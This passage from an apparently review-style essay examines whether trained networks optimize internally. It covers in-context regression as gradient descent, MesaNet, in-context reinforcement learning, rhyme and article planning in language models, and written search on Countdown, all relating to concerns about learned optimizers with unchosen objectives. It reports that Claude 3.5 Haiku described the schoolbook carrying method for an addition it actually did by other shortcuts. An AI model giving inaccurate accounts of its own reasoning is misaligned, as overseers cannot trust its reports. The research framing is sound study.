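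These networks received each xᵢ and yᵢ joined in a single token. When the researchers supplied them as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Shortly before its performance jumped to that level, its first layer became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token. The first layer apparently joined each input to its output, and the second fitted the data. Training took about ten times as long and succeeded only when the first layer used softmax.

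### From examples to ordinary sequences

The 2022 networks were trained directly to learn from examples. Because language models are trained to predict the next token, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used that task instead in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. In the simplest version, each token was a list of numbers, and the next token was that list multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so a network could not do well by memorising matrices and had to estimate each one from the tokens it had already read.

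A single layer of linear attention again learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly, this time on the error in predicting each past token from the one before it. Training also set the learning rate and the starting estimate. In a six-layer network, the researchers replaced the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter formula, with almost no loss in performance.

The evidence for full transformers with softmax comes mainly from probes and error curves. Probes could predict the next token from the activations more accurately at each deeper layer, which is consistent with the model gradually improving its estimate. A network with seven attention layers had almost the same prediction error as seven steps of the researchers' algorithm. This match is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the network. Still,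 another algorithm that improves at a similar rate could produce similar curves.

The first layer of these transformers joined neighbouring tokens, as in the 2022 experiment. Induction heads, which are circuits that researchers have found in language models, begin with the same step. They then look for earlier tokens similar to the current one and predict whatever followed them. This is closer to looking up an answer than to fitting a rule, and it works much like the softmax average that gave 3.9 above. In the experiments, the error of this kind of lookup grew as the tokens became longer lists of numbers, while the error of a fitted linear rule hardly changed. When the lists were long enough, the researchers could replace the softmax in any layer after the first with linear attention with little loss of performance, which suggests that the later layers were fitting a rule.

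The trained transformers could also solve regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, although they had never been trained on any. In training, every token had determined the next one, so the networks treated every pair of neighbouring tokens as an example, including unrelated pairs such as y₁ and x₂. This slowed their learning and made their predictions briefly worse before they improved. Adding a specially trained separator token between examples helped considerably.

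### When training reaches the gradient step

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) caution in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that a transformer needs very specific parameters to run such an algorithm, and that training may not find them. They showed that, with the best possible parameters, one layer of linear attention performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent on regression tasks, rescaling the different directions of the input before the step. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they also showed that each layer can perform one gradient step in a network with several attention layers.

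The corresponding question for next-token prediction is harder, because each token depends on earlier ones. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied sequences in which every token is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix that rotates each coordinate without changing its size. They proved that training with an idealised form of gradient descent, from a suitable starting point, produces a transformer that performs exactly one gradient step as it reads the sequence, if the first token's distribution is symmetric enough, such as a normal distribution centred on zero. Simulations from random starting values gave parameters of a similar form.

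However, the learned step often predicts badly. Suppose the tokens have a single coordinate, and half the sequences have size 1 and half have size 2. For a sequence of size s, one step with learning rate a gives a prediction of as² times the correct value. The best learning rate is 1 for the small sequences and 1/4 for the large ones, but the layer must use the same rate for both. Training settles on 17/65, or about 0.26, because errors on large sequences add more to the training loss. Predictions are then about 5% too high for large sequences and 26% of the correct value for small ones. With normally distributed first tokens, Zheng and colleagues proved that predictions average one-fifth of the correct value, regardless of sequence length.

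They also proved that training does not lead to plain gradient descent when every coordinate of the first token is always 1. In their simulations of this case, the layer learned something closer to a preconditioned step. So what a network learns depends on its data even in this simple setting. More layers can make up for a poor single step, but the proof covers only one layer.

### Faster methods and Bayesian answers

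Deeper networks may instead use Newton's method. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions after successive layers matched those from successive rounds of Newton's method, with each middle layer equivalent to about three rounds.

In linear regression, the best weights depend on the inverse of a matrix computed from the inputs, and Newton's method repeatedly improves an estimate of that inverse. In the example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), it converges faster than gradient descent. If η is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the first gradient step predicts 3 instead of the correct answer, 6, and each further step halves the remaining error. Newton's method, starting from the same prediction, squares the error as a fraction of the correct answer, so the fraction falls from a half to a quarter,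 then to a sixteenth.

| Prediction after | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 3 | 3 |
| 1 more round | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 more rounds | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 more rounds | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 4 more rounds | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Newton's method also works better than plain gradient descent when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Fu and colleagues found that transformers can learn from such data too, which is evidence against the idea that they use plain gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against GD++, which also corrects for this difference. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed by construction that transformers can approximate similar methods for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. The construction doesn't show whether training produces such transformers.

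Another account describes the answer that the network reaches instead of the steps it takes. In Bayesian statistics, the best prediction combines the examples with prior knowledge of which rules are likely. If the rules in training follow a normal distribution and the examples contain noise, the best weights come from ridge regression. With one input number, the formula is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ),

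where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the rules. For the two examples above, with λ = 1, w is 10/6 and the prediction for 3 is 5 instead of 6, because the formula allows for the possibility that noise made the outputs too large. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that trained transformers followed ridge regression closely at every noise level it tested, and that the method they seemed to use changed with their depth.

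A network that trained on only a few rules can do better by remembering them. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the best prediction, which is an average over the known rules, weighted by how well each fits the examples. Suppose the only rules in training were y = x and y = 2.5x, with a noise variance of 1. The second rule fits the two examples better and gets 87% of the weight, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6.9. This is the memorising solution that competed with ridge regression in the task-diversity experiments described earlier. If the examples might come from several families of rules, the ideal predictor fits each family separately and weights the results by how plausible each family is. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this method as its standard of comparison.

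The Bayesian account is compatible with the others, since gradient descent and Newton's method are both ways to approach the Bayesian answer. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) suggests that small transformers resemble gradient descent because it is the best approximation their size allows, and that larger ones come closer to the ideal answer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) summarises the proposed reason, which is that more layers allow more steps. A match with ridge regression is therefore weak evidence of learned optimization, because a network could reach the same answer without an iterative search.

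### Whether pretrained language models do this

Researchers trained all these networks on artificial sequences. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that the results therefore reveal little about language models. Training a network on regression examples until it can learn from regression examples does not explain why a network trained on web text can learn from examples.

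They also object that the hand-built layer from 2022 needs some parameter matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, while those in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, are much denser. In another model, GPT-J, the parameters kept changing during a stretch of training in which its in-context learning stayed about the same, so no single setting of the parameters can be essential. The first objection seems weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and dense matrices can have the same product as sparse ones.

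Another objection is that language models often answer differently when the order of the examples changes, whereas gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but the models could still be doing something similar. A language model processes each token without seeing later ones, so in a network with several layers, the early examples go through their updates without information from the later ones. Even a gradient-based method would therefore depend somewhat on order. Von Oswald and colleagues noted in 2023 that simply stacking their gradient layers in such a model gives a biased and slower algorithm.

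Shen and colleagues then compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA-7B by giving the model up to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, either in the prompt or as data for further training. The results were clearly different. With eight examples, further training reached only 42% accuracy on the news task, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The ten most probable next words also overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order.

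This is good evidence that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning the whole model. But the 2022 hypothesis concerns a much smaller rule, which exists only in the activations. The researchers tried to test this hypothesis by training a single matrix in one layer, but acknowledge that they could not check every part of the network where such a rule might be. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, still lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to bring under a single framework.

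### Building the optimizer into the layer

If language models benefit from fitting rules to their input, a layer designed to do this well should help them. The 2023 study introduced the mesa-layer, which finds the best-fitting linear rule for everything read so far instead of taking one gradient step. On the artificial sequences, a network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed a seven-layer transformer. But the mesa-layer had to process its input one token at a time, which made training slow.

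In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle and trained language models with up to a billion parameters. At every token, each mesa-layer minimises the squared error of a linear rule over the earlier tokens, penalising large weights and counting tokens further back less. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution in rounds. The researchers normally used 30 rounds, but letting each calculation stop when it was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine without hurting performance. When they instead cut the number of rounds equally everywhere, predictions got worse, especially late in the text.

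At a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text better than the other recurrent models it was compared with, and about as well as a transformer on passages of the length used in training. It was better than the transformer at learning to unscramble words from 100 examples, with 10.1% accuracy against 7.0%. It was worse at retrieving facts from earlier in the text, scoring 41.8% against the transformer's 52.3%. A fitted rule compresses what the model has read, whereas ordinary attention can go back to the exact words.

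MesaNet shows that solving an optimization problem during the forward pass can be useful for predicting real text, but engineers supplied the procedure, as they did the tree search in AlphaGo Zero. Von Oswald and colleagues write that training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". Training determines which numbers each layer treats as inputs and outputs, and so what each layer's rule has to predict. A network can therefore have objectives that nobody chose even when people wrote its search procedure, although the idea of a learned optimizer usually implies that both were learned.

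### Learning from reward

A network can also learn in context from the results of its own actions. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on many related tasks, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The network's input included its last action and reward, and its memory was reset only when a new task began. After training, with its parameters fixed, it tried out the machines and increasingly chose those that paid well. Its performance was close to that of algorithms theorists had designed for the problem. In visual mazes, it usually found the target faster on its second attempt at the same maze.

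The name is short for reinforcement learning squared and refers to a slow learner that produces a fast one. The second learner can be fast because it only has to handle tasks like those in training, just as the attention layer's learning rate suits only inputs of a familiar size.

Improvement of this kind doesn't require search. Any good policy for slot machines has to depend on which machines have paid out so far. A network could count wins and losses and apply a fixed rule, such as trying every machine a few times and then staying with the best. This heuristic takes the history as its input, so to an observer it would look like learning.

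Algorithm distillation gets a similar result from prediction alone. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded the training of many reinforcement-learning agents, from first attempts to skilled play, and trained a transformer to predict each agent's next action from the record so far. In new tasks, the transformer explored, found rewards and improved over successive episodes with no change to its parameters, and it needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from. This worked only when its input covered several episodes. A transformer trained only on records of expert play did not improve in the same way, because those records contain no learning to imitate.

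This is a direct case of a model that becomes capable by predicting an optimizer. The transformer may have learned to run a learning algorithm of its own, or it may have learned to estimate how skilled the recent play was and predict slightly better play. Both would produce improvement, so the behaviour alone does not show which one it learned.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked inside a model that had trained on ordinary text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), they gave Llama 3 70B simple decision tasks in its prompt and looked for the temporal-difference error, a quantity that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use. It is

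r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the learner expected from the old situation, V(s′) is the value it expects from the new one, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If a learner expected 5 points, receives 1 and now expects 6 more, with γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. The result was better than expected, so the learner should raise its estimate for the old situation.

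The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into simpler features, and found features that closely followed this error. Changing these features disrupted the model's value estimates and its performance, so the model was using them. Next-token training can therefore produce part of what a model needs to learn from reward. But estimating how good an action has been is different from comparing possible futures, and the model may use its estimates only to predict what a player in the text would do next.

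### What fitting data optimizes

Whether fitting data makes a network an optimizer in the 2019 sense depends partly on how many steps the network takes. One gradient step from zero applies a fixed formula without comparing rules. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) builds on the known result that the equivalence also works in reverse, so any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as linear attention over its stored training data. The same arithmetic can therefore be described equally well as fitting a rule or as retrieving similar examples, which makes it hard to call a single step a search.

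The case for calling the network an optimizer is stronger when it takes several steps, because each layer then starts from the rule the previous layers reached and moves to one with a lower error. The base optimizer does the same during training, so anyone who calls gradient descent an optimizer has little reason not to call a network that runs it internally one too. The objective is also fairly explicit. In the 2022 construction, each layer replaces the outputs yᵢ with the part that the current rule does not yet explain. In the example with η = 0.2, the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2 after the first step, so the activations contain the remaining errors, which the next layer can reduce. In a workshop version of *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues accordingly define mesa-optimization as constructing an internal learning objective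 and then solving it by optimization.

That definition does not specify what the objective must evaluate. Here the options are possible rules, and the criterion is how well they fit numbers the network has already read. This criterion does not rank states of the world, and the network cannot lower the error by acting. Even a perfect regression algorithm inside a language model would therefore not choose outputs for their effects.

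Such an optimizer can still pursue the wrong objective outside its training conditions. The transformers that treated y₁ and x₂ as an example are a small, harmless case. Their internal objective was to predict every token from the one before, which agreed with the training loss on the sequences they had trained on. On regression problems, they kept minimising the error of those predictions even though half of the pairs were meaningless.

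These experiments are good evidence that, when every sequence poses a new problem, gradient descent can produce a network that solves it by an internal optimization nobody programmed, at least in small transformers. They are much weaker evidence that such a network would plan. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would need to do both. It would have to learn from its observations how the environment responds to its actions, then use that knowledge to compare the actions it could take.

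## Planning inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so it might never select a later word before writing an earlier one. Rhyming couplets are a convenient way to test this, because the last word has to both make sense and rhyme. A model could write the second line without planning its ending and select a rhyming word only when it reaches the end, or it could select the last word first and write a line that leads up to it.

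### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In at least some poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, chooses the last word of a line before writing the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's activations at the line break represented "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line without planning the rhyme in advance.

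A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or words that end in an "it" sound. For a given prompt, the researchers can trace which features strengthen which others and draw a diagram of the steps from input to output. Because the diagram describes the substitute, which reproduces the model imperfectly, the researchers treat the diagram as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in the model itself.

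In the diagram for the carrot poem, the sound of "grab it" led to features for that rhyme, which led to features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line also changed, because the "rabbit" features strengthen features for comparisons, which lead to "like a". Changing the planned word worked only at the line-break token. In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

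Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or the substitute model may have lacked the features needed to detect a plan. Their diagrams gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result therefore shows that a general language model can plan a line of verse, but not how often it does.

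### Why predicting a future word is not enough

Some researchers have inferred planning from probes alone, reasoning that if a probe can read a later word from the activations at an earlier position, the model must have planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe could also predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning.

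They propose two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it later, beyond the very next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only. The carrot poem meets both conditions, since the representation of "rabbit" affects the ending and the words before it.

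Hanna and Ameisen also tested a claim about planning that was based on probes. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe did fairly well on Llama-3 8B, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the second animal should have appeared in the first story. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change.

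The models may have stored the animal at several positions, and the experiment changed only one of them. But the sentences also showed little sign that the models had prepared for the animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals. A successful probe is a good reason to try an intervention, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, but it doesn't replace that test.

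### "An" before "accountant"

The simplest case of backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen studied is the choice between "a" and "an". A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant". The right article depends on the noun that follows it. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 call for "an". They tested five models from the openly available Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

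All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, even before "accountant". The share of correct "an" answers rose with size in the middle of the range, but passed 80% only in the model with 14 billion parameters. A companion test suggests that the smaller models' errors were not simply due to lacking the answers. Given a story in which four of five dogs leave, they wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

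In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and strengthened other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen removed such planning features in the cases each model had got right. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where that article was "an". In the cases a model had got wrong, they made the features five times as strong, which greatly raised the probability of "an" where it was correct and hardly affected "a". Boosting random features did not help. These results make sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the noun only to override it.

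The boost also worked in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models already had the connection from noun to article, but few of their planning features were active when the models failed. Hanna and Ameisen call these mechanisms nascent.

Two simpler explanations are possible. The "accountant" feature might happen to raise the score of "an" directly, without acting through other features. The researchers tested this by freezing all the other features while they changed the planning features, and the effects became much weaker. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the models behaved the same way.

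Ordinary next-token training rewards this kind of planning directly. A model that ignored the noun and used only the proportions in this dataset would lose an average of about 0.78 bits per article, while a model that had worked out the noun would lose almost nothing. The people who wrote the training text usually had a noun in mind when they wrote the article, so predicting the article well means inferring the noun.

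The skill does not seem to be general. In a Spanish version of the task, where the model chooses between "el" and "la", Hanna and Ameisen found far fewer planning features, and changing them had little effect. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks.

### Planning a whole line

To study longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets whose first lines came from a larger model in the same family. The larger of the tested models rhymed more than half the time, and the one with 14 billion parameters about 60% of the time. These models often already represented the rhyme by the end of the first line, but they seldom used it to plan the second line.

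Instead, a model usually began the second line with little preparation. A few words before the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieved the sound it had to match. When the researchers switched these features on near the start of the line, most of the models rhymed more than two words early. Some produced one rhyme after another, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

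To test for backward planning, the researchers suppressed the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened a different one. The two largest models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so the early representation does affect the ending. The words in between also changed. To test whether these changes helped lead to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the new line and the original one, then had the model finish each while they kept strengthening the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed words had done little to make it more likely.

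The models did prepare for some words a short distance ahead. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active shortly before that word and seemed to set up a phrase like "in the night". The researchers then strengthened such features while the models continued simple stories. Even the largest model adjusted the preceding words to suit the chosen word, and produced coherent text containing it, in only about 10% of outputs.

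In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from four families including Qwen-3. To change a planned rhyme, they took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the scaled-up difference at a single token. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without the intervention. The researchers call implicit planning universal in these models, though weaker in small ones.

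In most of the models, however, this worked only at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing the network's internal representation of that word's sound is much like changing the prompt. A model that uses the word only when producing the rhyme would respond in the same way, so this result is weak evidence of planning.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from a second test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word without knowing that it should rhyme. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. One line, written while the model was being pushed toward words like "light", ran "Soaring above bathed in a golden", which makes "light" an obvious next word. So the earlier words in the second line do help to produce the rhyme. But a model could pass this test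 by preparing only the last few words, which fits the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. The two studies seem to disagree mostly about how much preparation counts as planning.

### Where the rhyme is stored

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared two places where a model might store the rhyme: the last word of the first line, where the model can look it up when needed, and the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit". In the largest Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and this signal grew stronger with model size.

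The researchers then replaced the activations at each place with those from a first line that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line used the new rhyme.

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information about the rhyme that it had stored at the line break. The probes found such information in the other models too, but it hardly affected what they wrote. In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carry most of it, and replacing only what they transfer had 90% as much effect as replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. These percentages are rough because they come from only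 five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be due to chance. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in this model and in Gemma-2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

### Addition by several shortcuts

Marius Hobbhahn and co-authors expected trained networks to be messy stacks of heuristics, and the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers fits that description. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model computes 36 + 59. One set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another handles only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but they found no sign that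 it had used that method.

One of these shortcuts can serve in many situations that look nothing alike. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model had to predict that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature was active in academic citations too, where the model predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume from the journal's founding around 1960.

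A model can also chain several steps without weighing alternatives. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct association between Dallas and Austin operated alongside these two steps.

None of these mechanisms is search, but a model has little need to search for addition or geography. It can add with a short fixed procedure and answer most geography questions from memory. These examples show that heuristics account for some impressive abilities, but they are weaker evidence about tasks for which no good heuristic exists.

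### From a goal word to a comparison

A model that writes toward a goal word is a learned optimizer in the 2019 sense only if it also chose that word by comparing alternatives. The carrot poem comes close, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and the model switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting.

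Nobody has shown that the model evaluates the possible endings by working out roughly what line each would need and preferring the one with the better line. It may have chosen "rabbit" only because the rhyme strengthened both words and "carrot" strengthened just one of them. An experiment could test this with two rhyme words that fit the first line equally well, one of which is much harder to lead up to. If the model avoided the harder word, and changing its internal estimate of the difficulty changed its choice, that would be good evidence of search. In the chess network, by contrast, interventions suggest that information about later moves affects the choice of the first move.

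Small transformers trained to find paths provide some evidence about whether models represent alternative plans. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) gave each map two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. They compressed the network's activations from before it answered into a coarse code, then measured how much information the code shared with each path. In cases the network solved, the code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the network did not take as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45.

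So the network keeps some information about a solution it does not use, but it could do this without comparing the two solutions. The transformers studied by Saparov and colleagues computed which points connect the start to the goal, and a network that does this would represent both correct paths as a by-product. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured shared information but did not alter it to see whether the network's choice changed.

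Detecting rejected options is also difficult. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that a probe may identify the unchosen option by detecting which option the model is about to choose and eliminating it. To rule this out, Sion built pairs of problems in which the model's choice stayed the same and only the continuation of the unchosen options differed. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignored the alternatives, since a different probe might have found them.

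On present evidence, the planning inside these models looks more like control than selection, in Demski's terms. An early representation steers the words that follow toward an ending, much as the goal compass steered the Manhattan network toward a destination. Any competition between endings may just reflect which one the context favours most.

### What changes with scale

Forward and backward planning both improve with model size in the Qwen-3 family, and forward planning improves first. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to learn separately how to prepare for a word in each kind of context. Training may therefore produce it only after simpler ways of lowering the loss have run out. If so, larger models should plan in more situations and further ahead.

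Size is not the only factor. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B but makes no comparable use of the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains the difference.

A later Claude model, Opus 4.6, also plans ahead when writing the carrot poem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers changed these words to "mouse" and "house", changed the carrots to cheese, and converted the edited text back into an activation. They then pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the edited and original versions. When the push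 was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often.

The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The details in the descriptions are also unreliable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports one that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Here the intervention matters more than the description, because it confirms that the model uses at least part of what the description reports. The evidence still comes from a single couplet, which researchers had already used to study Haiku.

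The trend with scale is therefore reasonable evidence that more capable models represent upcoming words earlier and write toward them more consistently. None of these studies measures whether larger models also compare more alternatives, so the trend provides little evidence either way about whether they search more.

Reinforcement learning might matter more for planning than model size. In pre-training, a model that predicts "a" where the text has "an" still continues from the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own text and has to continue from whatever it wrote, and Hanna and Ameisen think this may put it under more pressure to plan. Comparisons between models before and after post-training are mixed so far. Maar and colleagues found generally stronger planning after post-training. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests,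 the models without post-training were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while those with it were much better at choosing between "is" and "are". The second task involves arithmetic, which post-training emphasises, so that improvement may have come from practice with arithmetic and not from learning to plan.

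## Search in the written reasoning of language models

A language model that reasons in text can spread a search over many forward passes. It can write down an option, work out where it leads, reject it and try another. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and this training reinforces any way of writing that leads to correct answers more often. Some of the resulting text reads like a search, with candidates and rejections that anyone can see without probing the model's activations.

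### What written steps add

A language model runs another forward pass for each token it writes before its answer. Each pass can use the results of earlier passes, because the text written so far is part of its input. The text also works as memory, because attention can return to any part of it.

Suppose a model has to tell whether a string of digits such as 1011010 contains an odd number of 1s. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision cannot do this in one pass once the strings are long enough. A model can handle strings of any length if it writes a running answer after each digit (here 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 means "odd so far"), because each step needs only the last answer and the next digit.

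The paper's main theorem generalises this result, showing that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. Attention looks up the gate's inputs, the rest of the network computes AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result for later steps to read. The computation can therefore have many more sequential steps than the model has layers. If the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For transformers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the input, the claim that writing steps adds power depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture.

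Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. Networks that wrote out the partial results could solve the task even with few layers. Control networks that were trained on the same partial results but could not read them back did much worse, so the benefit came from the extra sequential computation and not just from more informative training data.

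*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, assuming a standard conjecture is true, a transformer still cannot tell in general whether one point on a map of one-way connections is reachable from another if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It can compute more if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length. All these theorems concern what a transformer could compute, not what training will produce.

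### A search on a number puzzle

In the game Countdown, a player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides numbers to reach a target. Suppose the player must use each of the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 once to reach 32. A model might write the following (an invented example).

| Written line | Role in the search |
|---|---|
| 30 + 4 = 34, which leaves 34, 25 and 3 | Tries a first step |
| 34 − 3 = 31, then 31 + 25 = 56 or 31 − 25 = 6 | Follows it and checks the results |
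| 34 − 25 = 9, then 9 + 3 = 12 or 9 × 3 = 27 | Backs up one step and tries again |
| Starting with 34 isn't working | Abandons the first step |
| 32 = 8 × 4, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3 | Works backward from the target |
| 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8 | Solves the smaller problem |
| 8 × 4 = 32, and I used every number once | Checks the solution |

With four numbers, there are 6 pairs and 4 operations to choose from in the first step, 3 pairs and 4 operations in the second, and 4 operations in the last, which makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible sequences. A fifth number multiplies this by 40. Even a model that can write at length therefore needs heuristics to choose what to try. Working backward from 32 saved most of the effort here.

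### Training on written searches

People mostly leave their failed attempts out of what they publish. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on such attempts helps a model. They used 12 hand-written search strategies to attempt 500,000 Countdown problems and recorded each search as text, including dead ends. Only 57% of the searches found a solution. They then trained one 250-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these records and another on the shortest correct solution to each problem.

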